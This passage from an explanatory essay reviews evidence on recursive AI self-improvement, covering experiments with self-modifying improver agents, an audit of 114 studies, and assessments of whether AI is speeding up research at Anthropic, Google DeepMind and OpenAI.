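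The evolved agent in AIDE² got close to its final grade after about 20 rounds, while the human-built agent took about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues rightly consider three runs too few to conclude anything. The evolved agent was at least not obviously worse at the job, which is notable because people had selected only the human-built agent for it.

Yang and Xu had a similar difficulty when they let their robot system rewrite the instructions that its improver follows. The new instructions led to higher scores, but each version had only three runs, so the advantage could have been chance. Their first attempt had failed, showing that an improver, like any other part of a system, can become too specialised in what it has practised. The system had filled the improver's instructions with details about operating one particular robot arm, and Yang and Xu had to add a rule that the instructions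 must apply to any robot.

#### Improving in a new subject

HyperAgents provides the strongest evidence that skill at making improvements can carry over to a new subject. Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had evolved while working on paper review and robot rewards, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 attempts to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved improvers made substantial gains, while the original improver typically made none. The evolved improvers had acquired general methods, such as keeping a record of what had worked and tracking performance over time.

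Chen and colleagues did not count this as a true swap test because the agents that did the tasks moved to the new subject along with the improvers, and could have brought useful skills with them. A later version of *Hyperagents* responds to this objection with a further experiment and attributes nearly all of the benefit to the improvers. However, the starting mathematics grader, like the paper reviewer before it, scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. An improver that had already learned to fix that problem would have a large advantage without being much better at anything else. Starting both improvers from a grader that already answered in the right format would show whether the advantage extends beyond fixing the format.

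Improvers may also make no changes to themselves. In the games that Xu and colleagues used, HyperAgents could rewrite its improver, but none of the changes it kept did so. When they adapted the method to improve an existing harness and explicitly allowed the improver to evolve, between 21 and 45 per cent of the changes kept were to the improver. On new fights in Combat, one such system scored 1.33, compared with 1.21 for a copy whose improver could not change. This suggests that letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but it is not a swap test, because the two improvers soon had different systems to work on.

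#### How often researchers run the right test

To find out how common these gaps are, Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems published up to October 2026. In 90 of them, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving. Each kind of claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | A test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 |
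| Gains build up from round to round | Such tests at several points in the run | 27 of the 45 that made the claim |
| The process works repeatedly | Tests of two or more complete reruns | 20 of 90 |
| The improver got better | A swap test with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that made the claim |

Of the 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, 23 reported some comparison, and the new method did better in nearly all of the comparisons. But most of them tested something else, such as whether it helps to let an improver change during a run, so more experiments of that kind would not show whether the improver itself had become better.

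The true figures may be lower. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and it made many more mistakes than the person who independently checked a random sample. Among the studies in that sample that called their systems recursively self-improving, 45 per cent used tasks kept out of all selection, compared with 60 per cent overall, and 14 per cent tested repeated runs, compared with 22 per cent overall. The audit also covers only what researchers reported, so a missing test does not mean that a system failed to improve.

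The missing tests matter because practice scores can be a badly misleading guide to transfer. In one study that Chen and colleagues describe, a self-improving agent reached 92.8 on its practice tasks, while its average on unfamiliar tests stayed within a point of its starting level. In another, a system for reading heart traces cut its practice errors from 40 to 21 per cent over three rounds, but its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third.

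Researchers would need to repeat the swap test over many generations of improvers to show that an intelligence explosion was under way. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that some systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce later changes, but that no study has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

Cost is a large part of the reason. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Srikanth and colleagues decided they could not afford enough runs to determine whether their evolved agent was better at making improvements. A large AI company could afford those runs and also let its system train new models instead of only rewriting the code around an existing one.

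## Evidence from AI companies that use their models to build new ones

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and evidence about the results emerged from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in autumn 2026. This evidence comes from real research programmes, so it bears more directly on recursive self-improvement than experiments that rewrite the code around a small model. But it is much harder to interpret, because staff numbers, computing power, data and training methods all changed as the models' contribution grew, and no company kept a comparison group that worked without AI.

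### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company with a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it did not try the unreleased models itself.

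Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR used it. METR placed each model on a timeline, where an unreleased model can be dated by when most Anthropic employees got access to it. METR then compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

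The unreleased models matter a great deal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. A jump might come from one unusually large model, whereas a lasting change is what recursive self-improvement would produce. The internal models rule out a jump alone. But a commentator who refitted METR's graph, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by a smaller change of pace also matches the data quite well. The estimates vary widely:

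| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's refit, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row is wider largely because difficulty has no natural unit. If analysts assume that the hardest tests are further apart in difficulty, the same scores imply faster recent progress. Most of the alternative assumptions METR tried fitted the data about equally well. METR says the figure in the third row may be lower because the numbers for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

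Even if the figure of 1.9 is correct, it does not mean that every skill is improving 1.9 times as fast. Suppose an index is a simple average of ten tests, eight of them on mathematics and code. If progress becomes twice as fast on those eight and stays the same on the other two, the index rises 1.8 times as fast as before. AECI is more complicated than an average, but it can also hide such differences. It leaves out much of the work whose quality people have to judge, such as designing a useful test for AI models.

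Growth in the index underlying AECI had also sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived, by 90 per cent in April 2024 according to Epoch AI. A change in training methods can therefore nearly double the rate of growth without much help from AI in the research.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR estimates that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI had let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was the biggest factor.

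In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is consistent with the overall pace of research only doubling, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must indeed have sped up by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation goes as follows:

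1. Models improve through better methods and through more training computation. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computation for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
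3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it by now might require a speed-up of about 10.

Cotra's result is close to the staff's estimate, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure. The polls counted emoji reactions, and she acknowledges that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than hers.

The second step is also open to a serious objection. It assumes that computation for experiments did not speed up as well, and METR's finding about training computation does not settle that. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computation for experiments. He uses a model in which:

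software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment computation)^0.45

In this model, tripling the rate of software progress through labour alone would take 7.4 times as much labour. If computation for experiments grew in proportion to labour, tripling both would be enough. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this growth in computation reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

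However, his argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, not on a published record of how much computation it spent on experiments. Some of the extra computation would also be an indirect effect of AI, since it would have been much less useful without models to write and run the additional experiments. The dispute is therefore partly about how to divide credit between computation and the models' work, which depend on each other.

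The amount of code written is another common measure, but it has problems too. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the increase still implies more than a doubling of researchers' output. His calculation depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

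#### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld these details because they could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this finding, which is important for the argument about recursive self-improvement.

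The missing evidence matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. In the public version of its risk report, the company said in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so the published data cannot establish whether AI had doubled the company's rate of progress.

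### Two statements from Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computation and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

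In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He meant that AI was helping to build its successors, which is a weaker claim than saying that each generation speeds up the next.

The two statements can both be true, because the October statement is about the pace of progress on an index and Kavukcuoglu's is about the causes of recent gains. If new ideas became twice as hard to find while AI doubled what researchers could do, progress would continue at its old pace, and AI would be a major reason it had not slowed. The statements may also differ because AI's contribution grew between October and late November, or because Kavukcuoglu was more optimistic than the company's data justified. Neither statement includes a comparison that would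 distinguish these explanations.

Google DeepMind's report shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without a visible change in the pace of its research. The amount of code AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how fast research is moving. The steady index doesn't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, since the two companies used different models and indexes and may have organised their research differently.

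### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. He published the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of code that the company had kept out of their training.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and gives a probability to each possible next token, and the calculation uses the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of 50 per cent counts as 0.69, and one of 10 per cent as 2.30. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in the test, so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*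 (2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures, which convert into typical (geometric average) probabilities as follows:

| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

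In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further reduction in loss normally requires a larger increase in computation than the last.

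The ratio of seven depends heavily on a slow baseline. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone reduced loss by 0.08, as much as three and a half years of progress at the earlier average rate. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over those years through reasoning and other later training. Part of the recent acceleration may therefore reflect renewed progress in an area that had contributed little for a while.

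The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the earlier trend but would not by itself explain a fall that began in 2026. The held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact.

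#### What better prediction means for breadth

Lower pretraining loss may be better evidence of broad improvement than a higher score after RL on mathematics. RL rewards success at tasks developers choose, whereas pretraining teaches a model to predict text about nearly everything. A better pretraining method can therefore improve its grasp of contract law, chemistry and research papers without a separate reward for each.

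But OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which is a narrow sample of that text. A company can improve its predictions of code by putting more code into the pretraining data, which Raschka mentions as one possible source of gains. The same change could fail to improve predictions of legal text, or make them slightly worse. To show that the improvement was broad, OpenAI would have to publish similar figures for text kept out of training, such as court judgments, medical notes and research proposals.

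Even then, a lower loss would not show which abilities had improved. A base model could become much better at predicting how researchers write up an experiment while remaining poor at choosing which experiment to run. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI notes that reasoning at length does not reduce loss, so loss also doesn't measure what a model can do with such reasoning.

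The record also doesn't show why loss fell. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Pachocki writes that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. This suggests that OpenAI expects AI's largest contribution to pretraining to come later, though AI may already have helped with the 2026 improvements.

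### Which route the evidence supports

These cases fit the indirect route to self-improvement better than the direct one. Models help people write code and run experiments, people use the results to train a new model, and any gain in breadth comes through that training. No company has shown that practice at coding alone made a model better at research, law or anything else. Companies can also train models on work resembling their own research, so a model that helps with that research may have practised similar tasks.

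Better pretraining could make the indirect route much faster. If AI found a more efficient way to pretrain models, a single run could improve a model in many subjects at once, without anyone having to build an environment for each. The published evidence does not yet link AI's contribution to faster progress in pretraining. METR's assessment links AI to faster progress at Anthropic, but most of the detail is withheld. OpenAI's record shows faster progress in pretraining but not how much AI contributed to it.

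A sceptic can explain nearly all of the public evidence without appealing to AI self-improvement. Anthropic hired more people and may have run many more experiments, and OpenAI returned to pretraining after a long pause. Both measures also focus on work with clear answers. Google DeepMind relied heavily on AI for code too, yet its progress continued at the same rate. In the sceptic's view, AI is a useful tool in a fast-growing industry, and its gains remain mostly in coding.

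This reading is hard to defend in full for Anthropic. METR saw the internal figures, ruled out faster growth in training computation and judged AI to be the main cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli's calculation credits AI with less than half of the acceleration, but that could still be a substantial contribution. The sceptic has a stronger case about breadth, because a faster rise in scores on well-specified tasks is weak evidence of progress on open-ended work.

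People also remain essential to the process. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. If AI made some of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, then by the bottleneck formula that work would have to make up about 55 per cent of the total for the overall pace to double. Even if AI did that work instantly, the overall pace would rise only to about 2.2 times the original. For the pace to rise much further, AI would have to take over more of the remaining work, including choosing which experiments are worth the computation.
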